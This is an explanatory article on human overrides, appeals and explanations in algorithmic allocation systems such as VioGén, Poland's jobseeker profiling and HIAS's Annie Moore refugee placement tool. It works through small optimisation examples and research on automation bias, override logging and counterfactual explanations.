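# Human override and contestability in automated allocation systems

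## Allocation systems, overrides and contests: the basic ideas

An allocation system is software that recommends or decides who gets a limited resource, such as a place on a training programme, police protection, a home or a donated organ. In many organisations a person, called the operator, receives the recommendation and may change it. The operator can be a caseworker, a judge, a planner or a manager. The affected person is the one whose benefit, treatment or liberty depends on the decision.

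Lawmakers often treat the human operator as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend a human role when governments use algorithms. Green concluded from research on such arrangements that people mostly cannot perform this role reliably. Whether human review still improves results, and with what drawbacks, depends first on what the software computes.

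### Three kinds of system

The simplest kind of allocation system is a risk score with a threshold. The software rates one person at a time, and a cut-off turns the rating into a decision. Spanish police use a score called VioGén in domestic violence cases. Officers ask the victim a series of questions and enter her answers, and the program returns a rating from no risk to extreme risk, which helps them identify the women most likely to be abused again. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025). Poland's job centres used a cruder score between 2014 and 2019. It sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 pieces of data, and each group could apply for different help.

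A priority list ranks people against one another, and each unit of the resource goes to whoever ranks highest when it becomes available. Waiting lists for social housing and transplants work roughly like this. Whether someone receives a unit therefore depends on other people's scores as well as their own.

An optimisation system computes a whole plan at once. Its designers state an objective, which is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and constraints, which are limits that every plan must respect. HIAS, an American refugee resettlement agency, began in 2017 to use such a system, Annie Moore, to suggest which community should take each arriving family. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, set out the calculation. Write u(i,t) for the number of members of family i whom a statistical model expects to find work in town t, s(i)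 for the size of the family and c(t) for the number of refugees the town can take. Let x(i,t) be 1 if the family goes to that town and 0 if it does not. The program then searches for the values of x that

maximise the sum of u(i,t) · x(i,t) over all families and towns,

provided that each family goes to exactly one town and that, in every town t, the sum of s(i) · x(i,t) over all families is no more than c(t).

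In an invented example small enough to check by hand, three households, A, B and C, must be assigned to three towns, X, Y and Z, one household to each. Their chances of finding work in each town, in per cent, are as follows.

| Household | Town X | Town Y | Town Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 30 |

Only six plans are possible.

| A goes to | B goes to | C goes to | Total |
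|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Z | 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 |
| X | Z | Y | 60 + 25 + 35 = 120 |
| **Y** | **X** | **Z** | **50 + 55 + 30 = 135** |
| Y | Z | X | 50 + 25 + 40 = 115 |
| Z | X | Y | 20 + 55 + 35 = 110 |
| Z | Y | X | 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 |

The best plan has a total of 135, so 1.35 households should find work on average. It sends A to Y, although A would do best in X, because B would lose more than A would by giving up X. A priority list can produce a different plan from the same numbers. If A chooses first, then B, then C, and each takes the best town left, A gets X, B gets Y and C gets Z, for a total of 120.

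Suppose an operator wants to change the result for A alone. With a risk score, the operator moves A across the threshold and nobody else's rating changes, although the extra help must still come out of somebody's budget. On a priority list, moving A up pushes everyone A overtakes down one place. In the joint plan, putting A in X forces B out of X, and B's move may in turn displace C. The operator has then looked at one household but changed the placements of two or three, and the highest total possible with A in X is 120.

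In practice, placing one family can disadvantage another that has not yet arrived. HIAS receives new families every week and each community has a yearly capacity, so a place given to one family in October is not available to another in June. Ahani and colleagues compared two ways of planning placements, using the agency's records from 2014 to 2019. Planning each week's batch by itself achieved about 90 per cent of the employment possible with perfect hindsight, while an algorithm that also weighed likely future arrivals achieved over 98 per cent. Both figures assume that the model correctly predicts who finds work. Much of the evidence on human review comes from scores and lists, where an operator can judge each case more or less on its own, so it applies only partly to joint plans.

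### Changing a decision and challenging one

An operator overrides a system by making a decision that differs from its recommendation. Contesting a recommendation or decision means challenging it with reasons or evidence that it is wrong, which anyone can do, including a colleague or a campaign group. An appeal is a formal contest by the affected person, and someone with the power to change the outcome must decide it.

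An operator's power to override a result and the affected person's right to contest it can exist without each other. Clerks in Polish job centres could refuse the group that the computer proposed for a jobseeker, but jobseekers could neither challenge the result nor demand that a person look at it, according to Jedrzej Niklas in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, likewise found that the profiling tool deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Correcting a result therefore depended on the clerks, and early statistics showed them overriding just under 1 in 100. They lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated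 Decision-Making* (2025).

In the reverse arrangement, no operator checks the case beforehand, but the affected person can appeal afterwards. That person knows things about their own life that no clerk does, but they may not know that software played any part in the decision, so they may not think to appeal.

### How much the human does

Arrangements for human review range from a person approving every case, as HIAS staff do with Annie Moore's placements, to no human review at all. Under deferral, the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The EDPS suggests that software for welfare claims should pass on a case when, for instance, income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. In an appeal-only scheme, a person reviews only the cases that somebody disputes, and the system's output stands in the rest. Full automation means that the output takes effect without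 a person reviewing the case, so an appeal-only scheme is full automation until somebody objects. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to match oversight to risk, with more formal and robust checks where a system threatens people's rights and lighter ones where less is at stake.

An organisation's official place on this scale can be misleading. Twenty of the 41 documents in Green's survey restrict decisions made "solely" by software, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a person who hardly ever intervenes. Staff rarely intervened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and benefit records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. They were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review (EDPS,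 2025). Some scholars call this kind of nominal human involvement quasi-automation.

### Why operators accept or reject advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

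The AI product was fictitious, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, at an error rate the researchers chose.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove automation bias, because the advice may be good. Spanish police can overrule VioGén's risk scores but accept them about 95 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. Those scores were badly wrong, but the figures do not show how often officers had grounds at the time to raise them.

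Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A 2025 study by Küper and colleagues may show this in 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and heavily on themselves, although they followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts these findings with an experiment in which a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw. The dermatologists' low reliance on AI does not by itself establish aversion, because the advice they rejected may not have been better than their own judgement.

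An operator may also have a good reason to depart from the advice, such as private information, meaning relevant facts that the operator knows and the system does not. HIAS staff expected a worse climate for resettlement right after the American election of November 2016, and by January 2017 they knew of concrete plans to cut admissions, but the official capacities changed only in March. Arrivals that fiscal year were 65 per cent of the capacity first approved. When Ahani and colleagues ran their forward-looking algorithm on that year's data with the original capacities, it reserved places for families who never came. The researchers concluded that staff should be able to override the forecast. Private information can also concern a single family. Ahani and Trapp (2021), in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, mention staff who know that a language spoken in a community is close enough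 to a family's own, where the software shows a mismatch.

Facts of this sort make it possible for a person and a system together to do better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*. Their software assigned some of 20 fictional patients to appointment slots, choosing the matches in which it had most confidence, and left the rest to one of 800 online participants. On average, results were best when the software placed two patients and the participant placed 18, and this division beat both the software alone and the participants alone. The researchers had deliberately given the participants more accurate information than the software. The most skilled 40 per cent of participants did best when they placed all 20 patients themselves.

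### Two comparisons

Studies of human review should distinguish two comparisons. The first compares a person using the system with a person working alone, and shows whether the software helps the operator. The second compares a person using the system with the system alone, and shows whether the operator improves on the software. If caseworkers decide better with a new tool than without it, that is a reason to buy the tool but not a reason to keep the caseworkers, because the tool might have done even better without them.

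Both comparisons face the selective labels problem, which is that outcomes are seen only for the option chosen. Bail is the standard example. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk score that a fixed formula converts into a recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. When the judge demanded cash, nobody could observe what that person would have done on a signature bond. Similarly, once household A has gone to Y, nobody will learn whether A would have found work in X.

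Randomisation solves part of the problem. The judge can err by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or by releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses court or offends. Only the second error shows up in the records. But cases were given the score at random, so the share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels out that unknown share, so the difference in error rate between the judge with the score and the judge alone can be calculated.

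Comparing the score alone with the judge is harder because the trial had no group in which the score alone decided. When the judge and the score agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In 9.4 per cent of the cases decided without the score, the judge demanded cash although the score favoured a signature bond, and how these people would have behaved under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers could therefore calculate upper and lower limits for the difference, but not a single figure.

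The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge, with or without the score, did better than the score alone at classifying who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime. When the judge saw the recommendation, he or she departed from it in about a quarter of cases. On this evidence, always following the score would have produced more errors, so that rate need not reflect algorithm aversion.

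Experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images, show a different pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same researchers had found both patterns among mostly older kinds of AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They called doing better than the human alone "augmentation" and doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone "synergy". These experiments did not concern allocation, and their results varied widely. Synergy is also a stricter test than a comparison with the AI alone, because a combination can do better than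 the AI but no better than the person alone.

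## How operators change a recommended allocation

An operator who disagrees with a computed plan can replace one assignment, lock an assignment and recompute the rest, change a constraint, change the weights in the objective, correct the data, or reject the whole plan. Several of these actions can place a given household in the same town, but they differ in how much of the operator's reason is entered into the software and in how they affect other households' assignments.

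### Moving or locking one household

In the example of three households and three towns, the best plan sends A to Y, B to X and C to Z. Forcing A into X lowers the highest possible total from 135 to 120, because A gains 10 points but B and C together lose 25, whichever of the remaining towns each gets. If B takes A's place in Y, B's chance of work falls from 55 to 30 per cent. If B goes to Z, B loses 30 points and C, who moves to Y, gains 5.

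This override raises A's chances from 50 to 60 but lowers the best possible total by 15. An interface that showed only A's chances would make the override look like a pure improvement. The lower total doesn't make the override wrong, since the operator may care about something the objective leaves out, such as A's relatives in X, and may think it worth 15 points. But the operator needs to see the loss to make that judgement.

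Swapping two households does not always give the highest total possible once the operator's choice is met. Suppose the operator wants C in Y. Swapping C with A, which is already there, puts A in Z and lowers the total to 110. If the operator instead locks C in Y and solves again, the program sends A to X and B to Z, for a total of 120. But B, which the swap would have left in X, sees its chance of work fall from 55 to 25 per cent. The operator may not notice this unless the software lists every household that moved.

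### Changing the constraints or the weights

Sometimes the operator's reason applies to more than one household. If X has no interpreter for B's language, the operator can forbid that match. The best remaining plans place A in X and have a total of 120, the same as when the operator forced A into X, but the software now records a fact about B and X that staff can apply to other families who speak B's language. Ahani and colleagues encode a forbidden match as a score of minus infinity, so the program never chooses it. The drawback is that constraints are absolute, so if an operator enters a mild preference as one, the program will satisfy it no matter how much employment is lost.

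Relaxing a constraint can raise the total. If X could take two households, A and B could both go there and C could go to Y, for a total of 150. A second place in X would therefore add 15 points, if the town can really support two households. At HIAS, the arrivals officer can raise a community's capacity or overrule an incompatibility by hand when a family would otherwise have nowhere to go.

The weights in the objective set how much one aim or group counts compared with another. Suppose A is a single-parent household and the operator wants jobs for such households to count for more. A gains only 10 points by moving to X while B loses 25, so the program keeps A in Y until a job for A counts more than 2.5 times as much as a job for B. Doubling the weight therefore changes nothing, while tripling it moves A and may also move many other single-parent households that the operator did not have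 in mind. This makes weights better suited to policy decisions than to decisions about one family. As an example of such a policy choice, Ahani and colleagues describe a fixed reward for every refugee placed, which would leave fewer people without a match but reduce total employment.

### Correcting the data or rejecting the plan

When the operator knows that a number is wrong, correcting it is usually better than overriding the result. Suppose A has a relative in X who can probably offer a job, so that A's chance of work there is 80 per cent rather than 60. With the corrected figure, the best plan puts A in X, B in Y and C in Z, for a total of 140. The override that seemed to lower the total by 15 points would in fact have raised it by 5. Any display that shows the loss from an override has this problem, because it calculates the loss from the same predictions that the operator may be disputing.

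If the operator drags A to X without correcting the number, A still ends up in the right place, but the program will make the same mistake the next time it solves the problem. But an operator who can enter any score can get any result, and a preference then looks like a correction of fact. Asking for evidence with each correction would make this harder.

Rejecting the whole plan conveys the least, since it shows that something is wrong but not what, though it may still start a useful conversation. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimisation systems in fields such as logistics and healthcare. One developer in transportation said that when customers object to a plan, it is almost always because of a restriction they had never mentioned, and the developer then has to update the model. Strange plans also expose bad data, so developers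 often check the model and the data together. Approving recommendations in batches, as staff do at the online retailer Zalando, can convey just as little if the operator cannot pick out single items.

Language models let operators request these changes in ordinary words. Lawless and colleagues list such systems for scheduling and supply chains, and note that most tools that turn words into optimisation models are meant for non-experts in optimisation. The difficulty is that a request can reasonably be translated in more than one way. If the language model writes "try to put A in X" as a constraint, A goes to X and the total falls to 120. If it writes the request as a bonus of 10 points for putting A in X, the allocation doesn't change, because the bonus would have to exceed 15. An operator who doesn't know the difference between a constraint and a bonus may not notice which one the software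 used, so the software should at least state its reading in plain words before it solves the problem.

### Annie Moore

Before HIAS adopted Annie Moore, its staff matched refugee families to communities largely by hand. The first version of the software put most of the controls described above on one screen. Ahani and Trapp describe a blue tile for each community, containing a green tile for each family assigned to it. Each green tile showed the family's score, which was the number of its members expected to find work. The top of the page showed the expected total for the whole group.

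A staff member could drag a family's tile to another community and, while it hovered there, see how the family's score and the total changed. After the move, the tile turned grey to show that the placement was no longer the optimised one, or red if the community lacked something the family needed. Hovering over a warning icon listed the unmet needs. A yellow border marked relatives or friends whom staff might want to place together, and staff could raise or lower a community's capacity with small arrows. They could then lock the placements they wanted and solve the rest again. The program kept locked placements even when the family and community were mismatched.

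When A and B were in the same weekly group, staff could see the problem with moving A, because the total on this display fell when they found B another place. The display had no information about families who had yet to arrive. Ahani and colleagues found that many families score highest in the same community, although some gain much more than others from going there. Staff who saw only the current scores might therefore fill that community's places early in the year with families who would have done almost as well elsewhere.

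The second version gives each place a value based on how much filling it now would lower the total for later arrivals. Suppose A arrives this week and B and C arrive later. With all three towns free, B and C could reach a combined total of 90. Placing A first leaves them fewer places.

| Town for A | A's chance of work | Best total left for B and C | Loss to B and C | A's chance minus the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
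| X | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Y | 50 | 85 | 5 | 45 |
| Z | 20 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

Y comes out ahead of X by 15 points, which is the price of forcing A into X.

HIAS cannot know who will arrive later, so the program builds imaginary futures by drawing at random from recent arrivals. For each future it calculates a "shadow price" for every community, which is roughly the amount by which the best total would rise if the community had one more place. It then averages these prices over the futures. If p(t) is the average price of a place in community t, the adjusted score of family i there is

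u(i,t) − s(i) · p(t),

that is, the family's expected number of jobs minus the price of all the places it takes up. The program recommends the placements with the highest sum of adjusted scores for the current group.

The screen still shows the original score as a number, and now shows the adjusted score as a colour. Green means that the family's expected employment outweighs the loss to later arrivals, red means the opposite, and darker shades mean larger amounts. When a staff member picks up a family's tile, the other families fade and every community changes to the colour of its adjusted score for that family. Staff can then look for an alternative placement that does little damage.

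The colours represent what the program maximises more accurately than the raw scores do, but they are still easy to misread. In the example, A's adjusted score is positive in both X and Y, so both towns would be green, with X paler than Y. The operator would have to compare two shades of green, while the printed number is higher for X (60) than for Y (50).

Staff can also correct the inputs, including the year in which a family should arrive and the total number of arrivals. The forecast of total arrivals determines how much capacity the program holds back. HIAS sets capacities at 110 per cent of the arrivals it is told to expect, so the researchers assumed by default that arrivals would fill about 91 per cent of the places. In a simulation of fiscal year 2017, when arrivals fell far short, entering the government's late revision raised employment from 95 to 97 per cent of the best possible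 with hindsight. The 2018 revision made little difference, because arrivals still came to less than half of the revised capacity. Underestimates did more damage than overestimates, because the program had already filled the best communities when the extra refugees came, and results worsened quickly. Staff therefore take a larger risk by lowering the forecast than by leaving it somewhat too high.

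All these figures come from running the algorithms on past records without staff involved. Ahani and colleagues did not measure whether overrides by HIAS staff raised or lowered employment.

There are now few refugee families for Annie to place. The government had just raised the annual refugee ceiling from 15,000 to 125,000, and the researchers expected the software to matter more as the American programme grew. Instead, the programme has been closed to almost all new arrivals since 20 January 2025 (HIAS, 2025). Church World Service's *World Refugee Day 2026* (2026) reports that the government set a record-low target of 7,500, then added 10,000 places in May 2026 reserved for white Afrikaners from South Africa. In September, HIAS (2026) objected to reported plans to limit the programme primarily to white South Africans again in 2027. It is unclear whether HIAS still uses Annie.

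### Reasons, approvals, limits and logs

An organisation can require operators to give a reason for each override. A reason code is an entry from a fixed menu, such as "family ties", "medical need" or "wrong data". Codes are easy to count. If staff repeatedly choose "language" for the same community, the software probably lists the wrong languages for that community. But a menu covers only the reasons its designers thought of. Free text can capture other reasons, but it takes longer to write and analyse.

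Swedish officials record their reasons when they depart from algorithmic advice. Such a rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which matters where staff are short of time, as the Polish job centre clerks were. Asking operators to also give reasons for a random sample of acceptances would reduce the imbalance, and might show whether they had looked at those cases at all.

Another rule is that a second person must approve the change. The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has rules of both kinds for children's claims. These rules govern decisions by people, not overrides of software, but the design problem is similar. Its *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026) requires a written explanation of the findings, and a consultant, usually medical or psychological, must sign it and take responsibility for its content. The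 examiner may help prepare the form but can take sole responsibility only in narrow circumstances, such as when there is no medical evidence and the claimant refuses an examination without good reason. If the claim comes back for reconsideration, a different examiner and consultant must review all the evidence independently. Without that independence, a second signature may delay the decision and do little to catch errors.

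Limits can apply to the number of overrides, sometimes called an override budget, or to how much each override lowers the calculated total. A limit on number treats a loss of 1 point like a loss of 15, which a limit on size avoids. If a manager had to approve any override that lowered the calculated total by more than 10 points, moving A to X would need approval, even if A had a likely job there and the move would actually raise the total. The manager therefore needs to see the operator's evidence as well as the calculated loss.

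A useful log records the recommendation, the information on the operator's screen, the final decision, the reason for it and the approver. With an optimisation system, it should also record whose placements changed because of the override. Suppose an operator locks person A into place X, and the program then sends person B to place Y instead of X. If the log lists only A's placement as an override, B's looks like an ordinary recommendation, and a later reviewer of B's case will not learn why B lost the place in X.

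Organisations can also use overrides to revise the model. Cautious developers can read the operators' reasons and correct a constraint or a data field, much as the developers Lawless and colleagues interviewed did after customers rejected a plan. A program could instead learn to predict operators' changes and make them automatically, but it would copy the operators' mistakes and prejudices along with their knowledge. Because of the selective labels problem, organisations cannot fully tell from later outcomes which changes came from knowledge and which from mistakes or prejudice.

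### When the screens restrict the reasons

Software can also limit an operator's judgement through the questions on its forms. The Social Security Administration's electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) took disability examiners through the legal test screen by screen and produced the official explanation of their decision, which judges read if the claimant appealed. It did not score or rank claimants. A September 2024 archive note on the agency's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)* states that eCAT no longer exists and that its successor, DCPS, is fully in place. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) nevertheless describes eCAT as though it were still in use.

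The test for adults has five steps. The examiner asks whether the claimant is doing substantial paid work, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches or equals one on an official list, whether the claimant could do their past work, and whether they could do any other work. The examiner stops at the first step that settles the claim. *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) explains that eCAT chose its questions based on earlier answers. If the examiner entered that the claimant was working, questions about that work followed. Otherwise, the examiner got different questions. A wrong answer could therefore lead to the wrong questions. Users asked for an alert when one section recorded a claimant as working and another did not.

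Talbert is concerned about reasoning that the screens have no place for. The law may allow an examiner to reach a decision by several routes. If mandatory software makes one of them hard to use, fewer examiners will take it, and the official explanation will omit it. A court could not then tell whether the examiner had rejected that route or never had the chance to use it, and the claimant could not challenge the omission.

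This could happen, but Talbert's main example from eCAT is weak because the software was enforcing written policy. Version 9.0 stopped examiners from using Rule 204.00, which concerns limitations unrelated to physical strength, to dictate the result of a claim. Under the agency's manual, that rule can never dictate a result and serves only as a framework for reasoning (Social Security Administration, 2024). eCAT also had text boxes where examiners could explain some difficult judgements, such as how to treat a claimant close to an age limit.

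The Inspector General's 2011 evaluation found that in offices that had not received training from the eCAT team, most examiners decided the claim first and filled in the screens afterwards. As a result, the official explanation did not always contain their whole rationale, although the software had not blocked any of it.

Examiners said that eCAT made steps hard to miss and new staff easier to train, and a second review by the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that it led to better-documented decisions. However, an internal study of one office in 2008 found no significant change in the quality of claims processed with eCAT.

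A stronger example of design restricting decisions comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make about people in its custody. Talbert cites an estimate that this cut releases by half.

Talbert proposes that agencies disclose the order of the questions, the conditions that open or close each path, and the features that shape the official record. Agencies might also need to consult the public before changes that substantially narrow the available reasoning or alter outcomes take effect. The proposal covers mandatory software that restricts lawful reasoning and also produces the record that courts review, so it would exclude minor screen changes. Disclosure would also help when developers translate a statute into code incorrectly, a mistake that an examiner working through the screens may be unable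 to detect. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 American court dockets and found that such mistakes led to results that departed from the law.

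## How an optimisation system can explain its recommendation

An operator who doubts a computed plan may want to know why the program chose that plan, why it did not choose another, or what would have to be different for it to choose the other one. In the example of three households and three towns, the best plan sends A to Y, B to X and C to Z, for a total of 135. The operator might ask why A is going to Y, why A is not going to X, or how good A's prospects in X would have to be for the program to send A there.

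Most research on explaining AI concerns predictions, and its methods do not answer these questions. Feature-attribution methods, for example, estimate how much each fact about a case raised or lowered its score. They might show that a parent's work experience helped to raise A's chance of work in X to 60 per cent. This explains the score but not why the plan sends A elsewhere when X is A's best town. The plan does so because of B's chance of work in X. If that were 35 per cent instead of 55, the best plan would send A to X, even though every fact about A, and so every explanation of A's scores, would be the same.

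### Why this plan?

With six possible plans, the operator can read the whole list and see that none beats 135. Real problems have far too many plans to list, but shadow prices, like those in Annie Moore, can provide a shorter argument. A shadow price is the amount by which the best total would rise if a limit were one unit looser. A place in X has a shadow price of 15, because a second one would raise the total from 135 to 150. A second place in Y would add 5 points, and a second place in Z would add nothing.

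The next table subtracts these prices from each household's chance of work. Bold marks the town where the plan sends the household.

| Household | Town X (price 15) | Town Y (price 5) | Town Z (price 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | **45** | 20 |
| B | **40** | 25 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 30 | **30** |

No household has a higher figure anywhere else. Every plan fills the same three places, so the prices subtracted always add up to 20 points, and no plan can have a higher total. The table also shows why A is not in X. After subtracting the prices, A does equally well in X and Y, while B does far better in X than anywhere else.

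Shadow prices hold only for small changes. A third place in X would add just 5 more points. Losing a place can also change the total more than gaining one. If Z had a spare place, losing the only place in X would lower the total by 30, because B would have to go to Z. With a matching price for Y, any price for X from 15 to 30 would pass the test in the table, so two correct programs can report different prices. Fellahi (2026) reports such a disagreement in *pyoptexplain*, where three solvers, the programs that search for the best plan, were run on the same small test problem. All three found the same best value, but the price of one limit was about −2.27 in two solvers and 0 in the third.

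Whole-number plans raise a further difficulty, because the calculation behind shadow prices allows the program to split a household between two towns. Splitting can raise the total when families differ in size, as they do at HIAS, but not when every household takes exactly one place. Fellahi gives an example in which five tasks must go to three production lines at the lowest cost. The cheapest plan costs 43 and uses only 3 of the first line's 6 units of capacity. One extra unit on that line would cut the cost by 2, because another task would then fit, but an operator who saw the spare capacity might conclude that the limit does not matter. In the version that allows split tasks, the extra unit is worth only 0.5.

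When Fellahi requested shadow prices for whole-number plans, most solvers gave an error or no answer. The solver HiGHS returned 0, which a user could take to mean that extra capacity is worthless. Fellahi's own software gives no shadow price for such a plan, but it lets the user loosen or remove a limit and solve the problem again.

### Why not the other plan?

Solving again is also the simplest way to explain why the program rejected a particular alternative. The program adds the requirement that A goes to X, finds the best plan that meets it, and reports the loss (here 15 points) and which households gain and lose.

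Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, discuss local governments that want to know why their district is not getting a new health centre. The planner can force a centre to open there, solve the model again and report how much overall access to health care falls. The researchers regard this as a partial explanation but recommend using it alongside more demanding methods because it takes much less computation.

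Each question needs another run of the solver. One developer told Lawless and colleagues about a version of a model that took 48 hours to solve, which would make this kind of questioning impractical. Software can save time by reusing some of the solver's earlier work. In Fellahi's tests on linear problems with 200 constraints, this cut the time per question with HiGHS from 16.1 to 1.7 milliseconds. It saved almost nothing on whole-number problems, where the search took nearly all the time.

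Sometimes a comparison shows that two allocations score equally on the objective. With A in X, the total is 120 whether B goes to Y or to Z. B's chance of work is 30 per cent in Y and 25 per cent in Z, but the program's choice between them is arbitrary. Kurtz and colleagues suggest justifying such choices by secondary criteria that the model leaves out. If the organisation has no such criteria, the honest explanation is that the program could have chosen either allocation.

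### What would have to change?

Sending A to X would tie for best if A's chance of work there rose from 60 to 75 per cent, because the best plan with A in X would then total 135, the same as the recommended plan. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. The caseworker can check, for example, whether a job offer in X would justify the higher figure, and A might use the explanation as grounds for an appeal.

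Even at 75 per cent, the program might send A to Y, because the two plans tie. Kurtz and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of counterfactual explanation for optimisation.

| Kind | What must be true after the change | A's chance of work in X |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one best plan sends A to X | 75 per cent |
| Strong | Every best plan sends A to X | Anything above 75 per cent |
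| Relative | Some plan that sends A to X has a total close enough to the original | 61.5 per cent, if 90 per cent of the original total is enough |

The strong explanation has no smallest change here, because any figure above 75 per cent would do. The relative explanation does not require the plan to be the best. At 61.5 per cent, the best plan with A in X totals 121.5, which is 90 per cent of 135, but the program would still send A to Y unless the operator overrode it.

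Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, give a formula for the weak kind, written for programs that minimise a cost. For a program that maximises a total, it becomes: choose c, G, b and x to

minimise ‖(c, G, b) − (c₀, G₀, b₀)‖,

provided that

- x maximises c · z over all whole-number plans z with Gz ≤ b,
- x belongs to D, and
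- (c, G, b) belongs to H.

Here c lists the score of every possible placement, G lists how much of each limited resource each placement uses, and b lists the limits. These are the inputs in an imagined situation, and c₀, G₀ and b₀ are the real inputs. The double bars measure the distance between the imagined and real inputs, for instance by adding up the sizes of all the changes. We write z for any plan within the limits and x for a best plan in the imagined situation. A plan is a list with a 1 for each placement it makes and a 0 for every other placement, so the total score of plan z is c · z. D is the set of plans with the desired feature, such as A in X. H is the set of inputs the person asking is willing to consider.

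The answer depends on the choice of H and on how distance is measured. If only A's chance in X can change, the answer is 75 per cent. If any score can change, lowering B's chance in X from 55 to 40 per cent is an equally small change, but A can do nothing about B's score and the organisation may not be free to reveal it. If distance is the size of the largest single change, the best answer raises A's score in X, B's in Z and C's in Y by 2.5 points each and lowers A's in Y, B's in X and C's in Z by the same amount.

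A correct answer may still not give the person who asked what they wanted. Kurtz and colleagues built a small example in which a program buys the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs. A supplier who sold nothing asks for the smallest change in her prices that would let her sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative answer is to cut her wheat price from 500 to 29.1. A basket with her beans and rice would then cost no more than the original basket, but the program would buy only wheat from her, because that would be cheaper still. The weak answer is to cut her bean price from 1,434 to 150 and her rice price from 1,336 to 75. When the researchers ran the program with those prices, it still bought wheat from her competitor, because that basket cost the same as the one with her beans and rice. They found no strong answer within two hours.

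### Finding the smallest change

Weak and strong explanations are hard to compute because a change to the inputs can also change which plan is best, so the software has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. A relative explanation avoids this because it needs only one plan that has the desired feature, respects the limits and reaches the target. The calculation still multiplies unknown prices by unknown quantities, which makes it harder to solve. For linear problems, where quantities can be fractions, Kurtz and colleagues replaced each product with a single unknown, the amount spent on the item. Under certain conditions, this produces a problem that standard methods solve quickly. In the largest class of problems from a public test collection, this method took about 5 seconds on average. The direct calculation, which measured changes slightly differently, took between 95 and 203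 seconds.

Explanations are far harder to find for whole-number problems. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a weak explanation exists is among the hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, even if only one constraint can change. Theorists believe that this class contains problems harder than ordinary whole-number optimisation. If they are right, these explanations would not be easy to find even with a machine that solved every ordinary problem instantly. The paper's exact methods took up to a few hours on problems with up to 40 items.

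Some questions are simpler because only one limit can change, and only in whole steps. The software can then try the nearest value first and work outwards. For each value, it solves the problem twice, once with the desired feature required and once without that requirement, and stops when the totals match. For household A, it would stop at the first step, because a second place in X is enough. Each step still requires solving two whole-number problems, but an organisation that can already solve its own planning problem could do this.

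For harder questions, Goerigk and colleagues published a faster, approximate method in October 2026. It tries random changes near the real inputs and uses the same pair of solutions to see which ones work. It then trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to separate the changes that work from the rest. Each question is whether a particular plan would meet the constraints under the new inputs. The researchers chose these questions because they had proved that, when the smallest change that works alters a constraint, some plan only just meets the altered constraint. Finally, the method looks for the smallest change in each promising branch and tries to move it closer to the real inputs.

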